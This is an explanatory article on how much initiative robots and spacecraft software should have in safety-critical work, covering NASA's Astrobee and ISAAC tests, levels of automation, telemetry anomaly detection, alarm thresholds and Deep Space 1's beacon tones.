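# Human oversight and machine initiative in safety-critical robot operations

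## What happens between a robot noticing a problem and someone acting on it?

Robots inspect spacecraft, search tunnels and carry passengers on public roads, often with no person beside them. An operator, the person who receives a robot's messages and can direct it, may oversee it from a control room, a crew cabin or a remote-assistance centre far from the machine. Machine initiative is the robot's authority to report, investigate or act without an instruction. Too much or too little of it is dangerous in safety-critical work, because a robot can wreck a vehicle or hurt someone by acting too freely, or wait too long for permission.

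This problem is difficult for space agencies because contact with a spacecraft is costly, slow and sometimes unavailable. According to NASA's *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)*, Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, might have a crew aboard for as little as six weeks a year. The ISAAC project, which began in 2019, developed software to look after the station the rest of the time. The software connects robots inside a spacecraft with its systems, such as power and life support.

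The project staged a fault on the International Space Station on 19 April 2021 (date from Smith and Bualat, 2022, *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)*). The robot was Bumble, one of three Astrobees, cube-shaped machines that fly around the cabin using battery-powered fans. The team injected a high carbon dioxide reading into simulated life-support telemetry, the stream of measurements a vehicle sends to its controllers. Bumble flew to a spot that stood in for an air vent and photographed it, and image-analysis software detected an obstruction, which was a printed picture of a sock. According to NASA's *Meet ISAAC, Integrating Robots with the Space Stations of the Future*, Bumble then called for help to clear the blockage. Smith (2020), in *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)*, described a sock as a typical item that might block a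 station vent.

Bumble was only one part of the system that found the sock. In Smith's plan for the test, most of the software would run on ground computers because the team saw no point in the extra work of hosting it on the station. Ground software, not Bumble, would watch the telemetry and detect the spike in carbon dioxide. A program called the Vehicle System Manager would then pick a possible cause, a blocked return vent in the Japanese Kibo module, and command the robot to go and look. The team also built a database that linked each component's function to its location, so that the software could work out where to send the robot. The entry for a vent could include the duct it connects to, its normal airflow, its position in coordinates the robot can use, and a method for detecting or clearing a blockage. For Gateway, the team intended nearly all of these programs to run aboard the spacecraft.

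### Six steps from detection to verification

Getting from an odd reading to a solved problem takes six steps: detect, decide to report, queue, confirm, act and verify. In the April 2021 test, the software and the robot did the first two and began the "act" step by going to look. People planted the fault and monitored the flight. The test left out everything else, partly because the hardware was lacking and partly because people have no reason to sort or doubt reports when there is only one staged fault.

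The process starts with an anomaly, an observation that differs from what people or software expect and may or may not be a real fault. In the test, the carbon dioxide spike and the object in the photograph were both anomalies. The spike showed that something was wrong with the air but not what, and the object suggested a likely cause.

An anomaly becomes a report when the robot sends a person a message about it or asks for help. An alert is a report meant to interrupt whatever the person is doing. Any rule for deciding which anomalies to report makes two kinds of mistake: false alarms, which are reports with no real fault behind them, and misses, which are real faults that go unreported. How often each occurs depends on where designers set the threshold and on the base rate, the share of inspected cases with a real fault. Bumble inspected one vent, which the team had already blocked with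 a sock. The result is decent evidence that the software can detect a sock in a vent, but it doesn't show how often the software would report one when the vent is clean. That false-alarm rate might matter more over months of unattended inspection.

Reports then wait for an operator in a report queue, which consists of the waiting reports and the rule that sets their order. With one robot and one fault, there was nothing to put in order. A backlog can make reports less useful. Astronauts film the space station's interior every few months so that staff on the ground can check for hazards, such as equipment stowed in a forbidden zone. Smith and Bualat reported that people reviewed these videos by hand, so slowly that their recommendations were often out of date by the time they finished. A queue can also cause alert fatigue, the slower or weaker response that people show after many alerts that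 needed no action.

Confirmation can mean a person's judgement that a report is correct or their approval of an action the machine proposes. An operator might agree that there is a sock in the vent and still refuse to let a robot arm near it. NASA's accounts of the vent inspection describe neither kind, and a judgement on the report would have meant little because the people on the ground knew what they had put there.

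A later Astrobee task was a better test of confirmation. In 2022 the robots photographed the seals around the station's hatches, which crews inspect about twice a year because a damaged seal could leak in an emergency. The best images resolved details of 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres and showed damage that the crew already knew about, including a divot of roughly 0.7 by 0.3 millimetres. Smith and Bualat reported that the station's flight controllers still judged the method not yet ready for routine use. Possible improvements included sharper images and a better interface for the analyst who reviews them. In other cases, people may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

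Acting also needs a distinction. Bumble's flight to the vent was an information-gathering action, one that only collects evidence. Removing the sock would have been an operational action, which changes the state of the vehicle or commits people to a response. NASA explained that in a fuller scenario a second robot with an arm would have cleared the obstruction, but no such robot was available on the station. Smith's plan filled the gap with a dummy command to Robonaut, a NASA robot with arms, which took no part. The plan has no step for a person's approval between detecting the blockage and sending that command. A dummy command can do no harm, so the omission cost nothing in 2021. On a real station it would be a decision about machine initiative, and somebody ought to make it deliberately. (Safing, an automatic move to a safe state such as isolating a module or halting non-essential activity,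 is a special kind of operational action with its own case for skipping approval.)

Verification means checking that the action worked. After clearing a real vent, an operator or a program would watch for the carbon dioxide level to fall. This could not happen in April 2021 because the gas reading was synthetic and the sock stayed where it was. Skipping this check in a real operation would be risky because the Vehicle System Manager had identified a blocked vent only as a possible cause. A robot could remove a sock and leave the actual fault elsewhere in the air system.

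### Levels of automation and two kinds of approval

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers long before Astrobee flew. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job and hands it to the computer only to carry out.
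2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action, tells the person in time to stop it, and otherwise carries it out.
7. The computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards.
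8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

The scale combines two things: who decides and who is informed. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mostly in how much the person is told. For a robot that inspects an empty spacecraft, designers have to choose how much it should report, because every message takes up somebody's attention and perhaps some of a radio link's limited bandwidth.

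A single number also describes most systems poorly. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in 2000 that automation can apply to four functions, each at its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the April test, software gathered the telemetry, interpreted it and chose where to inspect with very little human input, but the robots aboard could not clear a vent at all, so rating the whole system as either high or low in autonomy would be misleading.

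Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose the levels of automation. A designer should first consider how the automation affects the person, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills that fade when a machine does the work. The designer should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. A designer can therefore automate the gathering and analysis of evidence heavily, but automate decisions with serious consequences less. This suits the vent case, where a wasted flight to a clean vent uses some battery charge, but an arm that pulls at the wrong object could break something that nobody is there to repair.

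Neither scheme accounts for time. An operator who approves an action in ten seconds and one who approves it the next morning are both working at level 5, although the two systems would behave very differently in a fire. The six-step chain therefore needs a separate place for the queue.

In practice, the most important gap on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, approval first, the machine acts only after a person agrees. Aviation researchers call this management by consent. At level 6, act unless vetoed, or management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. The two can lead to the same result when the operator is attentive and in contact. If nobody answers, the machine leaves the sock in the vent under approval first, but sends the arm to remove it under act unless vetoed.

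So the choice depends largely on which mistake is worse, and that can change with circumstances even for the same fault. Rising carbon dioxide would have been urgent for the seven people living on the station in April 2021, but one of them could also have gone to look at the vent. On an empty station, nobody is breathing the air, so clearing the vent can probably wait until a controller has studied the photograph. A leak on the same empty station is more urgent because air keeps escaping while the request for approval waits in a queue. A veto protects anyone only if the warning arrives, the operator understands it, and the order to stop gets back before the machine moves.

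Working systems often combine the two arrangements. *Astrobee* (Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues) describes robot control software that lets an operator load, preview and start a flight plan. Starting the plan amounts to approving all of it in advance. During the flight, the operator can pause the plan and skip steps, so each move goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The software also refuses to send a command if the operator asks for a position too close to a forbidden zone.

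### What Astrobee still needs people for

The staged fault lasted part of one session. Astrobee's operating record covers more than six years and gives a better idea of how much human help such robots need.

Alexandrov and colleagues count over 165 real-time sessions on the station since 2019, with more than 1,200 hours of console support, when ground staff were running or supporting an activity. Astronauts took part in about 220 of those hours, or roughly 1.3 hours per session. A typical session with SPHERES, the free-flying robots that Astrobee replaced, could take four hours of an astronaut's time, much of it spent changing batteries and gas canisters and watching the experiment. Astrobee recharges itself at a dock and needs much less crew time.

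How long the robots have flown is less certain. NASA's *Lessons Learned from Astrobee Operations on the International Space Station* gives more than 1,200 hours of "cumulative free-flyer operation" by April 2024, but this figure probably counts console hours rather than flying time. A battery charge lasts at most about three hours in flight, and the session counts for the three robots add up to 215. One full charge per robot per session would therefore come to about 645 hours, though recharging during a session could raise that total. Either way, hours are a rough measure of dependence on people, because they don't measure how often an operator had to step in.

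Operators on the ground watch every Astrobee throughout its flight, usually with one operator per robot. The robots have software that maps obstacles and can stop a flight before a collision, but it does not run during station operations because it needs too much computing power, the robots move slowly compared with astronauts, and staff check that the path is clear before a robot moves. This is sensible on a crewed station with cameras and people everywhere, but an empty station would need another way to check the path.

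Navigation has been the most persistent problem. An Astrobee works out its position by comparing camera images with a stored map and by tracking its own motion. The map goes out of date as cargo bags move and the lighting changes. Alexandrov and colleagues define a robot as lost once its estimated position drifts by more than 1.5 metres. Ground staff can often recover it with simple commands to move to a given position. If that fails, an astronaut may have to carry the robot back to its dock or restart it.

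Better software has reduced this burden. On recordings from 12 station activities, the original navigation software lost track of the robot's position twice, and its replacement, AstroLoc, never did. The sample is small, but AstroLoc's position estimates were also more accurate. ISAAC had pushed for more robust navigation because its long surveys depended on it. *ISAAC*, by Smith, Bualat and colleagues, reports that in the April 2021 session an Astrobee collected images from 145 viewpoints over about two and a half hours of flight without crew assistance. The robot still had help. During the survey that followed the vent inspection, Bumble bumped into stray cables and had to untangle itself, and NASA credited ground operators with some "timely help". Accounts of robot autonomy in space are easy to misread because a robot working "without crew" may still have help from people on the ground.

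Bumble got caught in cables again that summer. NASA's *2021 Astrobee Overview* (2021) reports that on 26 July a second Astrobee, Honey, gripped a handrail in a spot that happened to give a view of the tangle. An operator on the ground used Honey's camera to work out how Bumble was stuck and then freed it. Honey's camera meant that no astronaut had to inspect the tangle, but a person still had to interpret the picture and decide which way to move.

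Hardware faults have been rarer and harder to fix remotely. Alexandrov and colleagues list four hardware problems: two in the dock, one in Honey and one in Queen, the third robot. Memory cards are a recurring weak point in both the robots' processors and the dock. NASA describes trying software and firmware updates from the ground first, then replacement parts, and finally sending the unit back to Earth. When a part of the dock failed, the crew installed a spare that was already aboard. Honey's corrupted card was more serious, and the robot left the station in October 2021. Pandemic limits on laboratory work delayed its return until August 2023.

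Astronauts also do a lot of work that never appears as a fault. They set the lighting, move equipment out of the way before a flight, swap experimental payloads and vacuum dust from the air intakes. Ground staff, too, have had more work than the designers expected. Training operators to handle poor navigation took longer than the planned hour, and most visiting researchers let the Astrobee team command the robots because anomalies were frequent.

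In 2020 Smith put the operator time needed to move cargo by robot at one hour for every hour of work. ISAAC's minimum target was to cut this to half an hour, and its goal was zero. The project later demonstrated cargo transfer between an Astrobee and a robot with an arm, but only in simulation. Astrobee remains in service. NASA chose the company Arkisys to take over its operation in the summer of 2025, and Arkisys ran its first customer activity that November.

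## How does a robot judge that something is worth reporting?

A robot looking after an empty station would collect far more readings and pictures than anyone on the ground could study. Before it reports anything, a detector has to score how unusual the data look, and a threshold determines whether the score justifies a report. It helps to set the two separately, although engineers often tune them together. The detector depends on physics and statistics, whereas the right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses.

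### Fixed limits and learned models

The simplest detector is a fixed limit. An engineer sets a normal range for a temperature or pressure, and software raises an alarm when a reading leaves it. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that many spacecraft monitoring systems still work this way. Fixed limits need little computing power, and an operator can see at once why an alarm went off. But they miss faults that stay inside the range. For example, a sensor could drift away from its backup for months without crossing a limit.

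The European Space Agency (ESA) tried to catch such faults on Columbus, its laboratory module on the International Space Station. ESA's *ORBIT-STAR* (2024) describes a demonstrator that Airbus built around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A network trained on normal telemetry should rebuild normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so the gap between the real and rebuilt values serves as an anomaly score. Forecasting the next reading and comparing it with the real one was unsuitable because past values on the chosen channels did not predict future ones.

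The small test used five telemetry channels and 25 occurrences of four kinds of anomaly and rare event from a period of more than ten years. The team replayed the data in a ground test facility rather than on the station. The autoencoder detected the failures that the module's hard-coded checks detected, as well as larger drifts and cases where one sensor behaved differently from its twin, which those checks cannot detect. ESA calls the false alarms on normal historical data "relatively low" without giving a rate.

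When one sensor of a pair got stuck at a constant value, the autoencoder missed the fault if the working sensor read about the same. When the two disagreed, it often flagged both as faulty. The network had learned that the sensors move together, so it reconstructed both at a value somewhere in between, which made both look wrong. An operator would learn that the pair had a problem but not which sensor to distrust. The team had also saved money by extracting only part of the normal telemetry, and early versions flagged harmless rare events as anomalies. Fixing this took more data than the team had collected.

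Rare but harmless events are a problem for any detector that looks for novelty. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses ESA records from two other missions. Experts had marked 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events in the first mission, and 31 anomalies and 613 rare normal events in the second. If software flagged all the marked events in the second mission and nothing else, about 95% of its alerts would be false alarms.

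The system retrains every month on the previous month's telemetry and uses the result to check the following month for anomalies, so it needs no labelled faults and can start in a mission's second month. It uses an autoencoder for the first mission and, for the second mission, a method that groups normal readings into clusters and flags points that lie far from them or in sparse areas. Each month it also adjusts its threshold by fitting a curve to the top 2% of anomaly scores, estimating the level that only 1% of scores should exceed, and moving the old threshold towards that level by at most 5%. It merges detections less than six hours apart into a single event, which spares operators repeated alarms but could hide a second fault behind the first.

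On the first mission, precision (the share of flagged events that were real anomalies) was 0.85 and recall (the share of real anomalies flagged) was 0.41. On the second, precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.62. The precision scores include a penalty for flagging long stretches of normal data. Most of the reports would therefore be worth reading, but the software missed more than half the anomalies on the first spacecraft. The team also chose the two model types after a statistical study of the complete data from both missions, which a new spacecraft wouldn't have. With monthly retraining, the software may also come to treat a fault as normal if it develops slowly enough.

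The same threshold rule can produce very different errors on different spacecraft. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method called Elliptic Envelope, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to the normal data and flags points far from its centre. For both missions, they set the limit at the 99.9th percentile of scores on a validation set. On six channels from the first mission, only about one alarm in 500 was real. On eleven channels from the second, every alarm was real, but the method found less than 7% of the anomalies. A percentile fixes only how much data counts as extreme, so it doesn't measure how likely an extreme reading is to be a fault.

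### Faults that were absent from training

Robots also have to detect damage to themselves. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, Khushiyant (2026) used vibration data from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone: six with healthy propellers, six with 5% of a blade missing and six with 10% missing. The software cut each flight into windows of about 1.3 seconds and, for each window, compared a statistical model of healthy flight with a model of damage to a particular motor's propeller. The score was the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the damage model fits the data than the healthy-flight model does.

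Khushiyant tested each of the 18 flights with models trained on the other 17. At a setting that caught 80% of the damaged windows, the likelihood-ratio method raised false alarms on 20% of healthy ones, compared with 42% for an autoencoder. The paper also claims 81% to 93% detection with only 5% false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. A majority vote over each whole flight caught all 12 damaged drones and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones, but six healthy flights are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

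This is a fair test of new flights but not of new faults, because the software had always been trained on the same sort of chipped blade from other flights. A worn bearing might fit neither model, and the ratio between two poor fits could be high or low more or less by chance. An autoencoder trained only on healthy flights has a better chance of flagging the bearing, but it would also flag a gust of wind unlike any in its training data. Running both kinds of detector seems sensible, with "unlike anything in the training data" as a separate type of report. The published tests on spacecraft and drones do not yet show how well that would work for faults nobody has recorded.

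### Comparing a new map with an old one

Telemetry covers only places that have sensors. A cargo bag drifting in front of a hatch may not change any reading, so a robot has to notice it by comparing its camera images with a stored map.

*Multi-Agent 3D Map Reconstruction and Change Detection in Microgravity with Free-Flying Robots* (Dinkel, Di and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method called FastCD for Astrobee. One robot's survey supplies a 3D model of the room, and another robot later takes pictures of the same room. The software projects one of the new pictures onto the model and predicts how the scene should look from the position of the next picture. The predicted and actual pictures agree if the room still matches the model, but if somebody has added a bag, its pixels land in the wrong place. Comparing only two pictures leaves it unclear which of two spots changed, so the software compares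 each picture with several neighbours, keeps the mismatches that line up, and marks the location in 3D.

The team tested the software in NASA's Granite Lab, where an Astrobee glides on an air bearing past imitation station walls. They added a cable, a crate, a cargo bag and a second robot in various combinations. The software detected the large objects, and most of its marks clustered around them. False positives sometimes appeared near the camera itself, and the results became much noisier when each picture had fewer than four comparisons. The software processed a batch of up to six pictures in under 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer, but the team expected it to run ten times slower on Astrobee.

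The station test was weaker evidence. Bumble and Queen surveyed the Kibo module three times each in June 2022, and the software picked out items such as a laptop and lights. But nobody had moved anything for the test, and the team used a simulated model of Kibo because the station was too cluttered to build a clean map from the robots' own data. The software therefore found things that were missing from the simulation rather than things that had changed since the last visit. The robots also mostly turned on the spot, which made their position estimates worse, and a picture projected from the wrong place makes an unchanged wall look changed.

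*Unsupervised Change Detection for Space Habitats Using 3D Point Clouds* (Santos, Dinkel and colleagues, 2023) describes software that detects changes from depth measurements, which depend less on lighting than ordinary pictures do. The software summarises each 3D scan as a set of blobs, then calculates the least "work" needed to rearrange the old blobs into the new ones. It removes the new blob whose removal reduces that work the most, and repeats this until no removal reduces it further. The removed blobs are the suspected changes. Because the method needs no list of known objects, it can flag an item it has never seen before.

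The lab results varied with the scene:

| Objects added | Type of scan | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Single depth image | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Two | Full map | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Three | Full map | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These figures count blobs rather than inspections, so they don't give the false-alarm rate for a vent or a hatch. In the three-object scene, the software missed an entire Astrobee parked at its dock, next to noisy data at the edge of the map. Comparing two full maps took about 75 minutes on a laptop-class processor. The method also can't handle objects appearing and disappearing between the same two scans, which is a problem on a space station, where the most common change is a bag being moved from one wall to another.

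Even a perfect map comparison would only find changes, and most changes aboard a station happen because people put things where they need them. To determine whether a moved bag is worth reporting, the software also needs information about what matters, such as the position of a vent or the boundary of a forbidden zone.

### Adding up weak evidence

All the detectors described so far can judge one reading, window or scan at a time. A slow leak may never produce a striking reading, but it can produce a long run of slightly suspicious ones. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these up.

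The test needs two probability distributions: f₀ for readings when all is well and f₁ for readings when the fault is present. For each new reading y, the software calculates the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(y)/f₀(y)), which is positive if the reading fits the fault better and negative if it fits normal operation better. It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + log(f₁(y)/f₀(y)))

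The software reports when the total passes a limit, η. It resets negative totals to zero so that a long healthy period can't push the total far below zero and delay later detection.

Suppose readings vary around 0 in normal operation and around 1 when there is a fault, with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a reading y is then y − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 contribute −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3, so the total goes from 0 to 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6. The total climbs even though none of the four readings would trip a fixed limit of 3.

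*Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (Srivastava, Pasqualetti and Bullo, 2012) gives the standard approximations for how a limit η affects false alarms and detection delay. The average number of readings before a false alarm is (e^η − η − 1)/D₀, and the average number needed to detect a real fault is (e^−η + η − 1)/D₁. D₀ and D₁ measure how different the two distributions are, and both equal 0.5 in this example. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every 285 readings and detection after about 8. A limit of 10 gives a false alarm about every 44,000 readings and detection after about 18. The formulas are rough at low limits, but the time between false alarms still grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows roughly linearly.

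*Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) recounts George Moustakides's proof that the test has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms. The proof applies when the two distributions are correct. In the basic version, successive readings must also be independent, but real sensors often have errors that persist from one reading to the next. The paper points to variants for unknown distributions and dependent readings.

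Khushiyant's version of the test scored each window by its distance from healthy flight instead of by a likelihood ratio. It detected every damaged drone, after about 21 seconds on average, but it eventually raised an alarm on every healthy one too. Any cumulative test will produce a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so a robot on a mission of several months needs a limit suited to that duration and a rule for resetting the total after someone investigates an alarm.

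For a patrolling robot, the delay also depends on where it goes. Srivastava and colleagues keep a separate total for each region and update it only when a reading arrives from there. If a robot divides its visits equally among ten regions, the 18 readings in the example become 180 visits. At five minutes per visit, including travel, detection would take 15 hours. Under their recommended schedule, the robot visits each region in proportion to the square root of its chance of a fault, so a region with four times the risk gets twice the visits. Regions where a fault is harder to tell from normal conditions also get more visits. An adaptive version sends the robot back more often to regions whose totals are rising, so it can check again before alerting anyone.

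### Where to set the reporting threshold

Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, in any common unit, and that p is the probability of a real fault given all the evidence so far. Sending a report has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the report is wasted if there is no fault. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

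With F = 1 and M = 99, the robot should report anything with more than a 1% chance of being a real fault. The rule assumes that correct reports and correct decisions to stay silent carry no penalty, that somebody can act on a report in time to prevent the loss, and that p is a real probability. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a probability, and Alcarria and colleagues warn that even their 1% tail setting does not guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate. Engineers have to check scores against known cases before they can apply the rule.

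A 1% threshold sounds absurdly low, so it is worth working through an example. A robot carries out 10,000 inspections, and 10 of them involve a real fault. Its detector catches 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy cases. The expected numbers are:

| | Report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| No fault | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.7 | 9,790.3 | 10,000 |

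The robot sends about 210 reports, and only about 5% of them identify real faults. The detector is good, but it wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases, and healthy cases outnumber faults by 999 to 1. An operator who opens 20 reports to find one fault may well conclude that the robot is broken.

The robot should still send its reports at these costs, because the 5% chance that a report is correct is well above the 1% threshold. The false alarms cost 199.8 and the missed faults cost 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, for a total of about 210. If the robot never reported anything, the ten faults would cost 990.

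That comparison sets the harm of a false alarm at 1 and leaves out any loss of operator trust. By the same arithmetic, reporting is no longer worthwhile once the total harm, including damage to the operator's response to later reports, exceeds about 4.9. Alert fatigue could plausibly raise it that high, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it does.

The base rate matters just as much. If only one of the 10,000 inspections involved a real fault, the same detector would send about 201 reports, and the chance that any one of them was real would fall to 0.5%. The robot should then not report a fault on that evidence alone. A designer who moves the detector from an old, leaky module to a new one therefore can't just keep the old settings.

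A second inspection helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the robot re-inspects each of the 210 suspected faults with a different sensor that has the same error rates, and reports only the faults that both sensors detect. It would send about 14 reports, of which 71% would be real, and the expected number of missed faults would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2. A second photograph from the same angle would help much less, because software that mistook a shadow for a fault the first time would probably do so again.

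Published benchmarks weight false alarms and misses very differently. The ESA telemetry benchmark ranks detectors by their F0.5 score, whose basic formula gives one false alarm the same weight as four misses. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) defends this emphasis by arguing that false alarms can trigger unnecessary interventions and use up limited resources. That is reasonable for a satellite if engineers must investigate every alarm and most faults are survivable. It would be a poor way to choose a leak detector for a crewed cabin, where one miss could easily outweigh 99 wasted inspections.

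### What a report should carry

An operator told only "fault detected" has to repeat much of the robot's work. Khushiyant argues that a report should state how severe the damage is, where it is and how confident the software is. His results show why the report needs a separate confidence for each part. For drones with 10% blade damage, the software put the probability of a fault at 92% but identified the right motor only 70% of the time. For 5% damage, the figures were 64% and 40%. An operator who trusted the location as much as the detection would often send someone to the wrong propeller. Khushiyant measured these figures on data the software had already seen, so performance on new flights may be worse.

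A location is most useful in coordinates that other machines share. NASA wanted the ISAAC maps to place objects within about 10 centimetres, so that an inspection robot could find an object and send its position to a robot with an arm. If the robot found a change by comparing maps, its report should also show the old and new views side by side, because a person can often quickly recognise an apparent anomaly as a bag that someone moved on purpose.

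A robot should also weigh supporting evidence from a different kind of sensor. In NASA's example of a suspected leak, a hissing sound and a cold spot at the same place would be stronger evidence than either alone. Smith and Bualat reported that an Astrobee with a microphone array had become the first robot to locate a sound source inside a spacecraft. Thermal sensing was less advanced, and in late 2022 a student team had only just taken on the design of a thermal camera for the robot.

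Operators will also want to know whether a similar anomaly has happened before. The Columbus demonstrator included a second program that searched old anomaly reports and command logs for related cases, but it worked only after the team had annotated the files by hand. Past reports listed only some of the affected telemetry channels and often used operators' names for measurements instead of the identifiers in the data system. The command logs did not record why anyone had sent a command. ESA concluded that existing reports were insufficient because the people who wrote them had never expected software to analyse them. These problems are easy to avoid on a new robot if its reports list every affected channel by its identifier and link each later command to the report that prompted it.

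### Failed sensing and negative findings

A robot that finds no fault may have seen a healthy vent, or it may have failed to see the vent at all. The record needs separate entries for these outcomes. In the example above, a clean inspection cuts the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, while a failed inspection leaves it unchanged. If 500 of the 10,000 inspections failed and the software logged them as clear, an average of 0.5 faults would go unreported as a result, about five times as many as the detector misses.

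Ordinary data processing can make it hard to tell which parts of a map the robot observed. NASA found small holes in one of its 3D maps, probably because Astrobee's depth sensor got too little signal back from a very dark surface, and listed interpolation as a possible way to fill them. Interpolation makes the map look better, but it also draws a smooth surface where the robot measured nothing. Astrobee also can't view everything from every angle, and thin objects such as wires may not show up in its depth data. A map meant for inspection should therefore keep a layer showing what the robot observed and when.

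Alcarria and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both fill gaps in their telemetry by repeating the last received value until a new one arrives. This standard technique avoids filling earlier gaps with later data, but it also makes a dead channel look steady. The Columbus autoencoder had trouble detecting this kind of constant value from a failed sensor. The detector should receive the age of each reading so that it can treat an old value as missing.

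The cumulative-sum test for patrolling robots handles missing readings well, because a region's total stays the same until a new reading arrives. But leaving the total unchanged may understate the evidence of a fault when the fault itself prevents the reading. Smoke can block a camera, and a power failure can disable the sensors that would have detected it. In such cases a failed inspection is evidence of a fault, and the robot should apply the same threshold to it as to any other evidence.

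## How does a distant spacecraft decide when to call Earth?

A distant spacecraft can get a report through only when someone on Earth is listening with a suitable antenna. NASA's Deep Space Network, the ground stations that communicate with distant probes, has a limited number of large antennas, and many missions share them. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues write in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that ground staff traditionally contacted a spacecraft daily or several times a week to download its engineering data. Engineers then spent a lot of time reading numbers that mostly showed nothing wrong. NASA also required new missions to pay for their own tracking time.

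Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed an alternative in the 1990s, while looking for a way to fly to Pluto on a tight budget. *A New Approach in Spacecraft Monitoring* (Sue, Wyatt and colleagues) describes a spacecraft that checks its own health and transmits one of four short messages. The network then schedules an antenna according to how urgent the message is. NASA tested the idea in flight on Deep Space 1, which it launched in October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies.

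### Four tones

*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* (DeCoste, Finley and colleagues) sets out what each message meant:

| Tone | Frequency | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | No need for contact | All functions working |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Make contact when convenient | A device reset itself after a radiation hit |
| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time, or the problem could get worse or data could be lost | Memory nearly full |
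| Urgent | 35 kHz | Make contact immediately, because the spacecraft cannot recover alone | Engine mount stuck |

The tones indicate only how urgent contact is and give no information about the fault. DeCoste and colleagues wanted people to think of a tone as a request to the ground rather than as telemetry, because anyone who thinks of it as telemetry can easily argue for including a little more information.

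The spacecraft sent each message as a pair of tones, one above and one below its main radio frequency by the amount shown in the table. Ground software cut the recording into short pieces, calculated the frequencies present in each, corrected for drift and added the results together. A steady tone builds up over many pieces, while random noise tends to average out. Four detectors, one per message, each produced a score, and the software reported "no signal" if the highest score fell below a threshold. The system was designed to detect very weak tones with 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of listening. According to JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, small antennas and cheap receivers can pick up such tones, leaving the large antennas free for other spacecraft.

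Deep Space 1 particularly needed frequent status updates because its ion engine pushed gently for months, and the spacecraft would miss its target if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust. If the onboard fault protection couldn't correct a fault, it would put the spacecraft into standby, a form of safing that also stopped the engine. With one telemetry session a week, the team might not find out for a week. A tone between sessions would cut that delay to a few days. The tone could not be continuous because transmitting used power that the engine needed, so the spacecraft sent tones for about 30 minutes at scheduled times.

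### Building the summary

A tone that signals a need for contact is useful only if engineers can identify the problem during the next session. Storing every reading since the last contact was impractical, and sending them all would have taken too long, so the onboard software prepared a summary with the most important data first. The summary began with a list of events since the last contact, such as limit crossings and changes of operating mode. It then gave "episodes", detailed records from the sensors involved whenever a reading crossed a limit, including data from shortly before the crossing. Snapshots of every channel, taken perhaps every 15 minutes, filled the gaps between episodes. The summary ended with data on manoeuvres and other events that engineers had requested in advance.

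The software also calculated averages, extremes and rates of change for each channel, and engineers could set limits on these as well as on the raw readings. The limits could vary with the spacecraft's activity. For example, a power reading that is normal while the ion engine is running might be worrying during a quiet cruise.

Setting the limits took months. The team began with values just outside the highest and lowest readings since launch. When it switched the software on in February 1999, several channels crossed their limits at once, because many of the limits were in engineering units and much of the data was in raw sensor counts. In March, some sensors that could only read from 0 to 255 returned negative numbers, and the team found that the flight software was mistakenly storing every value above 127 as a negative number. After a workaround, a few temperature channels still raised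 alarms because the spacecraft was cooling as it moved away from the Sun.

The spacecraft's engineers supplied new limits in June, but false alarms continued. The onboard software could sample once a second, much faster than the data sent to the ground, so it picked up brief excursions that the ground normally missed. These were real events, but not faults. The spacecraft also turned to photograph asteroids for navigation, which moved power and temperature readings outside their usual ranges, as the engineers confirmed was expected. The team widened its definition of a manoeuvre to include these turns, so that the manoeuvre limits would apply. When the team asked engineers for limits suited to each activity, it generally got a single set and was told to use it for everything.

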